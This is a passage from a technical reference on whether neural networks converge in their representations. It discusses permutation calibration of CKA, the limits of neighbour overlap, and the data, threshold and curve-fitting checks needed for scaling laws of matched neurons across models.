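The other effect comes from depth. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score, so deeper models had more chances to score well. Under mild assumptions, the highest of M chance scores exceeds their average by at most an amount proportional to √(log M). This bound grows slowly. For a vision model with 12 layers, replacing a 24-layer language model with an 80-layer one raises it by about 10%. But larger models are usually wider as well as deeper, so the search picks the maximum from scores that width has already inflated.

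### Calibrating the whole procedure

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by permutation. They shuffle the captions so that each image gets an unrelated one, then repeat the entire analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Every layer gets the same shuffle. They do this at least 200 times and set a threshold τ that about 5% of the shuffled results exceed. A raw score s then becomes

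calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ))

A perfect score stays at 1, and a score at or below the threshold becomes 0. Suppose a small model scores 0.55 against a threshold of 0.40, and a large model scores 0.70 against a threshold of 0.60. Both calibrated scores are 0.25, so the apparent improvement disappears.

In simulations with unrelated models of up to 128 layers, calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still gave deeper models higher scores. Calibrating the maximum itself, which includes the selection step in the calibration, removed the trend.

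The formula also corrects for width in the simple case above, by this reference's calculation. The threshold in that case is about (d/n)/(1 + d/n), and substituting it into the formula gives a calibrated score of ρ², the true value.

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the 2024 comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 image–text pairs. The table shows the rank correlation between each similarity score and the language model's capability.

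| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The correlation of 0.45 for linear CKA is still a moderate trend, so that result alone would be weak evidence that convergence was an illusion. The result for unbiased CKA is more convincing. Calibration removed most of the evidence that CKA rises with capability, but all 204 pairs remained more similar than chance by both CKA and neighbour overlap.

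Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close to one another, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. As further evidence, they used a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close inputs. After calibration, it showed almost no similarity between networks, whereas neighbour overlap did show similarity. They present their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one, because models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

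### Objections to the calibrated result

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that neighbour overlap uses only the order of the distances, while CKA uses their size. The measures therefore differ in more than whether they capture local or global similarity, and it isn't clear which difference is the important one.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) report results in *Back into Plato's Cave* that support this objection, although they did not run the analysis for that purpose. They included representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of inputs by distance in each model and correlates the two rankings. RSA is global, like CKA, but depends only on order, like neighbour overlap. Among 19 language models from the original study, the score for predicting Wikipedia text accounted for 69% of the variation in calibrated RSA and 73% of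 the variation in neighbour overlap, but only 32% of the variation in calibrated CKA. A global measure can evidently keep much of its trend after calibration if it compares ranks.

Calibration might also distort a trend. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that calibration changed the trend for the LLaMA-1 language models from 0.68 to −0.85, and that features of single models predicted the drop. Some of this is expected from a correction for width, since width is a feature of a single model. But a strong negative trend would mean that larger models are less alike, which is a much stronger claim than that they aren't converging. LLaMA-1 has only four sizes, so the reversal may not mean much. It is still a good reason to test a calibration method on data where the true trend is known.

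Shuffling also can't remove similarity that comes from the inputs. Two photographs with similar pixels tend to get similar vectors even in a random network. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, by Cui, Kumar and colleagues, reports a CKA of 0.99 between the first layers of two randomised image networks, but only 0.95 between a pretrained network and a fine-tuned version of it. Subtracting the part of each similarity table that the raw images predicted lowered the scores to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the fine-tuned pair. This comparison used only 20 images, so the width effect probably contributed to the 0.99. In a larger test, however, ordinary CKA could not distinguish any of 50 trained pairs from random ones in the third and fourth blocks of the network, while the corrected version distinguished all of them.

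For neuron counts, the untrained-network baseline, which gave few matches, covers much of this problem because those networks receive the same structured inputs.

### Whether ten neighbours make a fine or a coarse test

Neighbour overlap survived calibration, but Koepke and colleagues question what it measures. With 1,024 inputs, ten neighbours are about 1% of the collection, and even the nearest may not be very similar. A photograph of a car and its caption may both have another car as their nearest neighbour because there are few cars to choose from. In a collection of millions, the vision model can match the photograph to a car in the same pose while the language model matches the caption to one about the same make, so the two models no longer agree even though each has found a closer neighbour.

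The researchers kept the original 1,024 items as queries and enlarged the collection from which the models' neighbours were drawn. As the collection grew from 1,024 to 15 million items, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. When they instead set k to 1% of the collection, the overlap was stable.

Finding the same ten items among 15 million is hard, and an overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level. The measure might therefore fall in large collections for any two models, however similar. To check this, Koepke and colleagues compared models that process the same kind of data. In collections of up to a million items, the overlap at k = 1 stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two language models and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two vision models from the same family. Same-modality scores fell by at most a factor of 2, while the overlap between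 images and text fell by a factor of 50. The overlap between two vision models from different families also fell much less than the overlap between image and text models.

This control shows that a larger collection doesn't always destroy the overlap. It is weaker evidence about why images and text disagree, because two language models read the same captions, while a caption leaves out much of what is in its image. Huh and colleagues had anticipated this limit and found that more detailed captions raised the overlap. Koepke and colleagues replaced the captions of a million images with descriptions of around 500 words. This raised the scores, but they still fell as the collection grew. The pattern also held when the best layers were chosen again at each size with Gröger and colleagues' calibration.

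The trend with capability also depended on neighbourhood size. It was clear with ten neighbours among 1,024 items, disappeared with ten among a million, and returned when the neighbourhood was enlarged to 1% of the million. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the original evidence reflects agreement on broad categories. They also argue that the local similarity that survived calibration and the global similarity that vanished both reflect this same coarse overlap.

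The difference between ranks and sizes explains better than coarseness does why calibration removes most of the trend from one measure and almost none from the other. The evidence for coarseness is strong, but if both measures reflect the same coarse overlap, it is unclear why calibration would affect them so differently.

The trend has also weakened in newer models. Koepke and colleagues fitted a line to the 19 original language models and used it to predict the overlap for 36 recent ones. When they measured capability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line's predictions were less accurate than using the recent models' average overlap for every model. When they measured it by text prediction or common sense, the line still had some predictive value. The vision models were the same throughout, which may have limited how far the overlap could rise.

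### Aligning images and text without examples

One way to test similarity scores is to see whether they predict something useful. In *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) tried to map images onto text without matched examples. The team includes Phillip Isola, who co-proposed the original hypothesis. Their method groups each model's vectors into clusters, matches clusters across models by their relations to the other clusters in the same model, and refines the result by rotating one set of vectors onto the other.

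Each mapping's score was the fraction of candidates that were closer than the correct match, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random. The average was 0.154 across 21 pairs of vision and language models. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million matched images and captions, scored 0.0006. When the images and captions came from different collections, so that no hidden pairing existed, the new method still averaged 0.236. The vision and language models therefore arrange inputs similarly enough for the mappings to be useful, although the matches are mostly coarse.

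Across pairs of models from fields including medicine, chemistry and astronomy, CKA accounted for 69% of the variation in the method's success. This supports CKA as a measure of similarity between particular models, but it doesn't restore the trend with model size, because a score can rank pairs usefully and still rise too steeply with width.

Schnaus and colleagues accept that the extent of convergence is unclear and cite both critiques. Researchers now largely agree that vision and language models share coarse structure, but they dispute how much finer the similarity gets as models improve.

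### What carries over to counting neurons

Dravid and colleagues' shuffled-input baseline already applies the most important lesson from the calibrated results, because it repeats the whole matching procedure, including search and selection. Most of the CKA trend disappeared under comparable treatment, but the growth in matched neurons remained. Gröger and colleagues also warn that shuffling must preserve groups when inputs come in groups, which supports shuffling whole documents instead of single tokens.

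The other lessons are harder to apply to neuron matching, and what follows is this reference's own reasoning. The width effect doesn't carry over directly, because it arises when there are too few inputs for the number of coordinates. More data therefore removes it, but doesn't remove accidental mutual nearest neighbours.

The fact that neighbour overlap survived calibration also doesn't show that neuron matching is safe. Neighbour overlap had 1,024 candidate inputs at every model size, whereas the candidates in neuron matching are neurons, which are more numerous in larger models. A larger model is therefore like Koepke and colleagues' larger collection. Finding the best match among 2 million neurons is a finer test than finding it among 40,000, which could lower the matched share even if the models agreed equally well at any fixed level of detail. It is therefore unclear whether k should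 stay fixed or grow with the number of neurons when measuring the exponent.

Building on Koepke and colleagues' control, researchers could match two training runs of the same model at each size, as well as models from different families. If the matched share fell equally fast in both cases, differences between families would not explain the fall. If it fell much more slowly between training runs, a denser pool of candidates alone would be unlikely to explain the fall.

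In another experiment, Koepke and colleagues increased the number of images for each caption from 1 to 12. Nearest-neighbour overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66. An image's nearest neighbours were often other images for the same caption, and these near-duplicates displaced the items that the two models had previously agreed on. Near-duplicate neurons could lower the matched share in the same way.

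CKA and neighbour overlap have a maximum of 1 at every size, but the maximum number of one-to-one matches is N, the number of neurons. A calibration formula that divides by this maximum would turn the rising match count into the falling matched share, so researchers have to specify whether they mean the count or the share by convergence.

None of these whole-representation measures can show whether individual neurons match, because rotating a model's coordinates doesn't change the scores. But researchers could help test whether a growing shared space explains the growth in matches by computing calibrated CKA and RSA between the MLP layers of the language models that Dravid and colleagues compared. If both stayed flat while the match count rose, a growing shared space would be a poor explanation. The existing results aren't enough to decide this, because they come mostly from images paired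 with text and from the outputs of whole layers.

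## Changing the threshold, the neighbourhood size and the amount of data

Trends in whole-representation similarity turned out to depend on how many neighbours researchers compared and how many inputs they used. The match count similarly depends on the k in mutual top-k, any minimum correlation and the data. A sensitivity check involves changing one of these settings, repeating the matching at every model size and fitting the exponent again. Testing a single size can't show whether the exponent changes, because a new setting might double the count at every size, leaving the exponent unchanged, or raise it by 10% at one end of the curve and 50% at the other, which would change the exponent.

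Researchers also need to work out how an artefact would respond to the same change. If a trend produced by chance would be as likely to persist as a real one, its persistence is not evidence against chance.

### Neighbourhood size

Dravid and colleagues varied k on one language curve (Pythia–OPT) and one vision curve (diffusion–OpenCLIP). A larger k gave more pairs, because every pair that qualifies at k = 1 also qualifies at k = 2. The exponents stayed below 1 and within a narrow range. They concluded that the trend isn't an artefact of the default k, and noted that the result fits their theory, in which a more permissive rule changes the constant c but not the exponent.

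Chance matching behaves in the same way. The derivation here is this reference's own. Take two models with N neurons each and a table of independent random correlations. Suppose that, on average, x other entries in a row would be higher than a given entry. When N is large, the actual number of higher entries in its row follows a Poisson distribution with mean x, and so does the number in its column. The entry makes a pair if both numbers are below k. Summing over the whole table gives an expected count of

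N · ∫₀^∞ P(fewer than k higher entries)² dx = N · k · [1 − C(2k, k)/4^k]

where C(2k, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from 2k. For k = 1 this is the N/2 of mutual nearest neighbours.

| k | Chance pairs | 40,000 neurons per model | 2 million neurons per model | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50N | 20,000 | 1 million | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25N | 50,000 | 2.5 million | 1 |
| 5 | 3.77N | 151,000 | 7.5 million | 1 |
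| 10 | 8.24N | 330,000 | 16.5 million | 1 |

Random directions in a shared space give the same numbers, so the earlier example of a shared space whose neurons grow as N^0.6 would keep its exponent of about 0.6 at every k. The stability that Dravid and colleagues found therefore shows that their exponent doesn't depend on using k = 1, but it doesn't show that the matches are real.

The check does help test another explanation, near-duplicate neurons. Suppose that all matches came from groups of interchangeable copies, and that these groups grew from two copies per model to four as model size increased fiftyfold. With k = 1, the average number of matched pairs per group would rise from 1.3 to 2.3. With k = 5, every copy in one model would match every copy in the other, so the average would rise from 4 to 16. The exponent would then be about 0.22 higher at k = 5 than at k = 1. Exponents that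 barely change with k are therefore some evidence against this kind of growth.

The factor by which the count rises from k = 1 to k = 2 is also worth reporting. In a random table it is 2.5. If every neuron had one clear partner and resembled the rest only by chance, the partner would always rank first, chance would decide only which neuron ranked second, and the factor would be 1.5. Large groups of copies would also push the factor towards 2.5, so a high value has more than one explanation.

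### Letting k grow with the model

A fixed k is stricter in a larger model, just as a fixed number of neighbours was in Koepke and colleagues' larger collections. A neuron's best match is the top 0.0025% of 40,000 candidates, but the top 0.00005% of 2 million. A small model may have one neuron for closing brackets, while a large one has several, for different brackets in different kinds of text. The large models' neurons then match only if the models also divide these cases in the same way.

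Keeping k/N fixed would test whether the falling matched share comes from this extra strictness. A study that used k = 1 at 40,000 neurons would use k = 50 at 2 million. If the matched share stayed level, the same proportion of neurons in larger models would still have broadly similar counterparts, and the original decline would reflect the stricter test. If the share still fell, the loss of counterparts would be harder to attribute to the test's strictness.

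Researchers can't answer this from the raw count, because the number of chance pairs would grow from 20,000 to about 92 million over that range, an exponent of 2.2. The share of neurons with at least one partner is a better measure, but it also rises in a random table, from half to nearly all. Researchers would have to run the rotation baseline at the same values of k and look at the difference.

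### Correlation cut-offs

Mutual top-k sets no minimum correlation at any k, so varying k doesn't show how strong the matches are. We recommend recording the correlation of every matched pair, which the matching program has already computed, and plotting how many pairs exceed each cut-off from 0 to 1 for each model size. Researchers can then fit an exponent at each cut-off.

If the exponent is the same at every cut-off, larger models have more matches of every strength, in the same proportions. If it falls as the cut-off rises, weak pairs account for much of the growth. Suppose the total number of matched pairs rises from 1,000 to 10,000 over a fiftyfold increase in model size, an exponent of 0.59, while the number of pairs scoring above 0.5 rises only from 400 to 1,600. The exponent for these closer matches is 0.35, so quoting only 0.59 would be misleading about how quickly shared neurons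 accumulate. If the exponent rises with the cut-off, matches become closer as models grow.

The full curve would also test the theory that Dravid and colleagues offer for the scaling law. In the theory, a feature of rank r has a cross-model correlation of 1 − (r/r₀)^β, where r₀ is the last rank to receive any isolation. It follows (the step is this reference's own) that the number of pairs above a cut-off t is

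r₀ · (1 − t)^(1/β)

The exponent is then the same at every fixed cut-off, and it also sets the shape of the curve at a single model size. With an exponent of 0.6, 38% of the pairs above 0.5 should also exceed 0.9. Researchers could estimate the exponent from one pair of models and compare it with the slope across sizes, which is a much stricter test than fitting the slope alone.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* comes closest to a published check of the cut-off. It tested two cut-offs on excess correlation besides 0.5, and the table gives the share of neurons that passed.

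| Minimum excess correlation | 25% of training | 50% of training | 75% of training | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.58% | 10.99% | 11.33% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 4.74% | 5.56% | 5.71% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 2.00% | 2.35% | 2.41% | 20% |

Raising the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6 reduces the final share almost fivefold, from about 4,200 neurons to about 900, but hardly changes the relative increase, so the trend is robust to this choice. However, the trend is over training time, with a fixed number of candidates, so this result can't replace a check on the exponent.

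These shares fall much faster than the theory's formula implies. With an exponent of 0.6, 78% of the pairs above 0.4 should also exceed 0.6, but the study found 21%. The comparison is rough because the study subtracted a baseline from each correlation. A constant baseline of about 0.38 would lower the predicted share to 21%, but the formula would then predict that 69% of the pairs above 0.4 exceed the middle cut-off of 0.5, and the study found 50%.

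The steep fall also makes a count at a single threshold sensitive to small shifts in the correlations. Around 0.5, raising the threshold by 0.1 roughly halves the count. If every correlation in GPT2-medium were 0.1 lower than in GPT2-small because its neurons' activations were noisier, its count would halve and the exponent between the two models would fall by about 0.7. Correcting for such a shift would raise the exponent from Gurnee and colleagues' counts from −0.2 to about 0.5. Over a fiftyfold range of sizes, the same shift would lower the exponent by only about 0.18. Gurnee and colleagues plotted the whole distribution of correlations for their three models, and a scaling study should do so at every size.

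Researchers could also drop the cut-off. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives each neuron a continuous score, its highest absolute correlation with any neuron in the other model. Averaging these scores keeps the information that a yes-or-no test discards. But the average tends to rise with model size by chance, because each score is the highest of more correlations. This isn't a problem when ranking neurons within one pair of models, as that paper does, but researchers comparing sizes would have to subtract a baseline.

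### The number of tokens

Dravid and colleagues varied the number of tokens from 1,000 to 100 million for one pair of language models, Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B. At each step they counted the matched pairs and measured the overlap with the previous step's set. The set became more stable as the number of tokens grew, and they chose 10 million as a compromise between stability and computation.

The overlap between samples is better evidence than the number of matches, because more tokens don't reduce the number of chance pairs. If sampling noise produced all the matches, two independent samples would give N/2 pairs each, but an average of 0.25 pairs would appear in both (this reference's own calculation). A stable set therefore rules out sampling noise as the main source of matches at that size. A shared space could still explain the matches, because the correlations it produces are real.

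The test used only one pair of models, so it can't show whether ten million tokens are equally adequate for every model size on the curve. Each of the two models has about half a million neurons, a quarter as many as the largest models, and there are reasons to think that larger models need more data.

The main reason is that larger models' neurons fire less often. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) ran over 20 million tokens through OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters and recorded which neurons fired. Larger models had more neurons that never fired, over 70% in some layers of the largest model, and their remaining neurons fired less often. Nearly all the neurons that never fired were in the first half of the network. The scaling study used half as many tokens, and four of its five language curves include OPT models.

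A neuron that never fires has no variance, so its correlation is undefined and it can't match anything, but it still counts towards N. If the silent share rose from zero to a quarter in both models as N grew fiftyfold, an exponent of 0.60 against all neurons would be 0.65 against those that fire. Silent neurons could thus explain only a little of the fall in the matched share. Voita and colleagues left open whether these neurons can never fire or only respond to patterns too rare to appear in their sample. If the patterns are just rare, more text would bring some of these neurons into the comparison.

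Neurons that fire rarely are a more general difficulty. Voita and colleagues found 5,351 neurons in the largest OPT model that detect particular tokens, usually variants of a single word, and fewer in smaller models. A neuron that fires once in 100,000 tokens fires about 100 times in a sample of ten million, which is probably enough to identify its partner. One that fires once in five million tokens fires only about twice in the same sample, so its best match depends heavily on those two tokens.

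The theory from Dravid and colleagues suggests how fast the amount of text needed could grow, if we assume that a feature's importance is simply its frequency. Since r₀ grows as N^(1/β), the importance of the last feature to receive any isolation shrinks as 1/N. In a model fifty times larger, these marginal features would occur a fiftieth as often, so ten million tokens would serve the largest models about as well as 200,000 serve the smallest. This may be too pessimistic, because importance also depends on how useful a feature is for prediction. Researchers could check with little compute by matching the smallest pair on 200,000 tokens. If the count fell well short of its value at ten million, the largest models would probably need more text.

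The larger number of candidates, by contrast, adds little to the amount of data needed. For neurons that fire often, the number of observations needed to keep accidental correlations below a given level grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 40,000 candidates to 2 million multiplies it by about 1.4.

Model size alone may not be enough to predict how much text is needed. *Sparsing Law* (2024) reports that, at the same parameter count, deeper and narrower models have sparser activations, though this holds only up to a certain ratio of width to depth. Two model families can therefore need different amounts of text at the same size, and the amount can jump within a family where the ratio of width to depth changes.

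Running the data check on every pair of models would be better, and it need not take much extra computation. Gurnee and colleagues calculated that storing two models' activations on 100 million tokens would take 36 petabytes, so they kept running sums from which they could compute each correlation at the end. A researcher using the same method could pause at one, three and ten million tokens, record the matches, and continue. One run per pair of models would yield a count and a matched set at each amount of data. Two separate samples of equal size would give a cleaner measure of overlap than successive steps of unequal size.

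### The number and kind of images

For vision, Dravid and colleagues varied the number of generated images from 1 to 50,000; their 2023 paper had used 1,600. The count levelled off and the overlap between successive steps approached 1, a clearer result than for language. But the pair they tested in 2026, a small diffusion model and OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, is the smallest on its curve. If larger models need more data, 50,000 images were more likely to be enough for this pair than for any other on the curve.

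They also asked whether generated images give different matches from photographs. They couldn't run photographs through a diffusion model, so they matched two image-analysing models, OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and DINOv2 ViT-B/14, once on photographs and once on generated images. With 25,000 to 50,000 images, the generated ones gave about 93% as many pairs as the photographs. The overlap between the two sets of pairs, meaning the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one, was about 0.8.

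These two figures imply that for every 100 pairs found with real images, about 86 reappear with generated images, 14 disappear and 7 new ones appear. Most matches therefore don't depend on the kind of image, though more pairs change than the totals suggest. The effect on the exponent is unknown because both models are small. The exponent would change if the loss varied with size instead of staying at 7%, and it might vary because the generators, and therefore the images, change along the vision curves.

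Dravid and colleagues report no equivalent test for text. They matched neurons in language models only on text from the Pile, the dataset on which the Pythia models were trained. Only about 3% of the validation text is mathematics, so ten million tokens include about 300,000 for matching neurons that respond to mathematics. Repeating the matching on other mixtures, such as one with more mathematics and code, would show whether the exponent depends on the choice of text.

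### A robust and a fragile result

The table shows two invented results for models with 40,000 to 2 million neurons. Each cell gives the counts for the smallest and largest models, followed by the exponent. The two results start with the same counts and pass the test of k equally well. In the fragile case, most of the growth comes from weak pairs, many pairs in the largest models change with the sample, and using ten times as much text raises the exponent.

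| Setting | Robust result | Fragile result |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1, no cut-off, 10 million tokens | 1,000 → 10,000 (0.59) | 1,000 → 10,000 (0.59) |
| k = 5 | 2,500 → 26,000 (0.60) | 3,000 → 31,000 (0.60) |
| Only pairs with a correlation above 0.5 | 600 → 5,800 (0.58) | 600 → 1,200 (0.18) |
| Only pairs found in two separate samples of 10 million tokens | 950 → 9,200 (0.58) | 930 → 4,000 (0.37) |
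| 100 million tokens | 1,010 → 10,500 (0.60) | 1,020 → 18,000 (0.73) |

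## How lost matches and short fits can distort the exponent

The exponent of a scaling curve can be wrong even if every matched pair is genuine. The matching rule may miss a growing share of true pairs as models get larger, and a power law may be the wrong curve to fit to so few points. Baselines for false matches can't detect either problem.

### How larger models hide true pairs

Mutual nearest neighbours loses a true pair if any other neuron in either model correlates more strongly with one member of the pair than its true partner does. About 80,000 neurons could do this when each model has 40,000, and about 4 million could when each has 2 million. Near-duplicates of the true partner are especially likely to do so. A neuron that fires rarely is also easier to mismatch, because its measured correlation with its true partner is noisy.

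Privacy researchers have measured the same effect in people. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) studies how often a technique picks the right person out of a database that always contains that person. In one example, a technique that identifies 99% of people among 100 and 80% among 1,000 should identify only about 21% among 10,000. As the database grows from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the number of correct identifications therefore rises from 800 to about 2,100, an exponent of 0.42, even though everyone has a true match at every size.

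Part of Rocher and colleagues' model explains how such losses can produce a power law. People with identical recorded details form a group, and guessing within a group gives one correct identification on average, however large the group is. The average number of correct identifications therefore equals the number of groups. With the distribution they use for group sizes, the number of groups eventually grows as n^d for n people, with d between 0 and 1 in the typical case (this last step is this report's own). Groups of near-duplicate neurons could limit a match count in much the same way.

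Biologists also use mutual nearest neighbours, which they call reciprocal best hits, to find corresponding genes in different species. *Direct link between convergent evolution at sequence level and phenotypic level* warns that the rule may miss true correspondences when genes have been duplicated. In *How far can you borrow?*, which uses gene matches to infer gene function in one species from another, the rule found fewer of the correct functions than one-sided matching in every group of organisms. The net loss was largest in two plants, whose genomes are rich in duplicates, but it was only 0.02 to 0.04 on the study's similarity score. Duplicates alone may therefore do modest damage, at least in that field.

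### A constant share with an exponent of 0.6

A simple model, which is this reference's own, shows how far lost matches could distort the exponent. Suppose that a fixed share s of neurons has a true partner at every model size. For each true pair, let p be the probability that a randomly chosen rival is closer than the true partner. The pair survives if all N − 1 rivals in each model fail to beat it, so the expected number of survivors is

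s · N · E[(1 − p)^(2N−2)]

where E is the average over true pairs. Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, proved the one-sided version of this formula for tasks such as recognising a face among k people. They assumed that the candidates are a random sample and that each candidate's score doesn't depend on the others.

As N grows, only pairs with a very small p survive, so what matters is how common those are. Suppose that the share of true pairs with p below some small value x is C·x^a, where C and a are constants. The number of survivors is then approximately

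s · C · Γ(1 + a) · 2^(−a) · N^(1−a)

where Γ(1 + a) is a constant close to 1. If a is 0.4, the match count grows with an exponent of 0.6, although the share of neurons with a true partner never fell.

For example, suppose 5% of neurons have a true partner, which makes 2,000 pairs in models with 40,000 neurons and 100,000 pairs in models with 2 million. If half of the pairs survive in the smaller models, about 10% survive in the larger ones, so the number of surviving pairs rises from 1,000 to about 10,500. This can happen even when true partners match well. Here, at most about 0.005% of rivals are closer than a true partner, which is two neurons in the smaller models but about 100 in the larger ones.

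Varying k would not reveal the problem. With mutual top-5, the number of true pairs in this example grows with an exponent of about 0.66, which could easily be mistaken for a stable result.

The value of a depends on how closeness varies between pairs. If true partners were no closer than random neurons, p would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, a would be 1, and the number of surviving true pairs would not grow. If some fixed share of pairs were so close that no rival could be closer, those pairs would eventually make up most of the survivors and the exponent would return to 1. An exponent of 0.6 requires some pairs to be much closer than others, but few to be certain to survive.

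The model also assumes that neurons that lose their true partner go unmatched, as they would if most of them pointed to hubs. If half of them were matched to a false partner instead, the example would gain about 500 false pairs at the small end and 45,000 at the large end, and the exponent would be 0.92. The model further assumes that the 95% of neurons with no true partner stay mostly unmatched, since false pairs among them would add a term that grows in proportion to N. The low counts after shuffling make this more plausible, but those counts reflect accidental correlations, whereas false matches here can also come from real correlations.

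### What the mathematics of matching allows

Better matching rules might not solve the problem. Statisticians study matching by scattering n random points, moving each a little, removing the labels and trying to work out which point is which. *Geometric planted matchings beyond the Gaussian model* (Schwengber and Oliveira, 2024) proves that in a fixed dimension d with noise of size σ, even the best rule makes on the order of n²σ^d mistakes, until most points are at risk of being mismatched. Two points closer together than the noise are easy to confuse, and the number of such pairs grows as n². If a rule made 80 mistakes among 40,000 points, it would make roughly 200,000 among 2 million, raising the share of mistakes from 0.2% to 10%.

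*Strong recovery of geometric planted matchings* (Kunisky and Niles-Weed, 2021) showed that the number of matching errors can follow a power law. For a range of noise levels, one-to-one assignment of n points makes about n^δ errors, with δ between 0 and 1. This would barely affect a scaling exponent, because the errors become a vanishing share of n and the number of correct matches still grows almost in proportion to n.

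In spaces with many dimensions, recovery fails much more abruptly. *Geometric planted matchings in high dimensions* (Wee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a rule can recover almost every pair when noise is below a threshold, but no rule can recover even a small fixed fraction when noise is above it. The threshold falls as n grows. By this reference's calculation, true partners in 1,000 dimensions need a correlation of about 0.14 among 40,000 neurons and 0.17 among 2 million. True pairs with a correlation of 0.5 would therefore be recoverable if neurons spread their activity over that many dimensions. Losing many strong pairs would require a space with far fewer dimensions or many near-duplicates. Weak pairs are easier to lose, and they add just as much to the count.

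Adding a third model can recover pairs that a comparison of two models would miss. Wee and colleagues score each possible triple by adding its three pairwise similarities, so a false candidate has to fit both other members of the triple. With three models, the correlation needed to match neurons among 2 million falls from 0.17 to about 0.15. The three-family curves of Dravid and colleagues lack this advantage, because requiring a match in two separate comparisons removes doubtful pairs but can't restore lost ones. Scoring every triple would be impossible with millions of neurons, but researchers could score only those drawn from each neuron's ten or so best candidates.

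### Planting known pairs

To measure the losses, researchers need to know the true pairs, which simulations can provide. Dalquen, Altenhoff and colleagues (2013) tested gene-matching methods on simulated genomes in *The Impact of Gene Duplication, Insertion, Deletion, Lateral Gene Transfer*. *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* comes closer to what a scaling study needs. It simulated people with 1,000 features each, added enough noise to reproduce a published identification rate among 157 people, then held the noise fixed while increasing the population to 865,000.

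A version for neurons could use the trained models themselves. The design is this reference's own:

1. Run a third model on the same text and choose 1,000 of its neurons. Their activations will be the shared signals.
2. Mix each signal with the activations of a random neuron in model A, and put the mixture in that neuron's place. Do the same in model B. The proportions set the correlation between the two planted neurons.
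3. Match the models by mutual nearest neighbours and record what share of the planted pairs comes back.
4. Repeat this for several correlations at every model size.

Mixing in real activations matters because, if researchers instead added random noise to a neuron copied from A into B, no other neuron in A would match the copy better than the original does. Half of the competition would then disappear. The experiment also takes little compute, because only planted neurons need new correlations. For two models with 2 million neurons each, that is about 4 billion correlations instead of 4 trillion.

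If the share of planted pairs recovered fell as N^(−b), researchers would correct the fitted exponent by adding b. The planted pairs would need realistic correlations, because matching might find a pair with a correlation of 0.9 at every size but miss most pairs with a correlation of 0.3.

Researchers could also separate the effect of having more candidates from other differences between small and large models. Zheng and colleagues show how to use the true candidate's rank in a large set to calculate accuracy for a smaller one. If 3 of 2 million neurons scored higher than a planted partner, the partner would still rank first among a random 40,000 about 94% of the time. If recovery in the actual small models were much higher or lower than this calculation predicts, something besides the number of candidates would have changed with model size. Researchers probably can't borrow an estimate from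 another field of how fast accuracy falls as candidates are added, because the rate varies a great deal. *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes* (2020) points out that it depends on both the classifier and the data.

### What three to six points can show

Fitting adds a separate uncertainty, even if the counts are perfect. Take a match count that follows

count = 2,000 + 0.02N

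so that models share a fixed core of 2,000 neurons plus 2% of the rest of their growth. At 40,000, 200,000 and 2 million neurons, the counts are 2,800, 6,000 and 42,000. This is not a power law, but a straight line on logarithmic axes gives an exponent of 0.70 and an R² of 0.98. The fit suggests that the matched share will keep shrinking towards zero, when in fact it levels off at 2%. At 20 million neurons, the fitted line predicts about 190,000 matches, less than half of the true 402,000.

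Even the six points on Dravid and colleagues' longest curve, for Pythia–OPT, may not be enough to distinguish a power law from a fixed core plus a constant share of neurons. Based on the models' published designs, the six pairs have average neuron counts from 36,864 to 778,240. Fitting a power law to count = 1,200 + 0.02N at those sizes gives an exponent of 0.71 and an R² of 0.986, close to the roughly 0.99 that Dravid and colleagues report.

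Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, warned against relying on R², because a low value can count against a power law but many other curves also give high values. They tested 24 data sets that had been described as power laws and found only one, the frequencies of words, for which the power law fitted well and no alternative was plausible. Their methods apply to how often values of different sizes occur, as with the populations of cities, and not to a count plotted against model size, but their warning about R² and their advice to compare rival curves still apply. *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) adds that a power law is hard to rule out with very little data, so passing a test on a small data set is weak support.

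An interval for the exponent would show how much each curve contributes. The intervals in the table were calculated for this reference, assuming an exponent of 0.60, an R² of exactly 0.99 and independent errors around a straight line.

| Points | Curves with that many points | 95% interval for the exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Pythia–GPT-2, OPT–Pythia–GPT-2, diffusion–DINOv2, diffusion–DINOv2–OpenCLIP | −0.17 to 1.37 |
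| 4 | Pythia–OPT–Qwen2.5 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| 5 | OPT–Qwen2.5, diffusion–Pixio, diffusion–OpenCLIP, diffusion–Pixio–OpenCLIP | 0.49 to 0.71 |
| 6 | Pythia–OPT | 0.52 to 0.68 |

A three-point curve alone can't exclude an exponent of 1, or even 0. The five- and six-point curves can exclude 1 if a straight line is the right description, so the average slope over the observed range is probably below 1. But the intervals don't account for any bend in the true curve.

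### Shared models and the choice of axis

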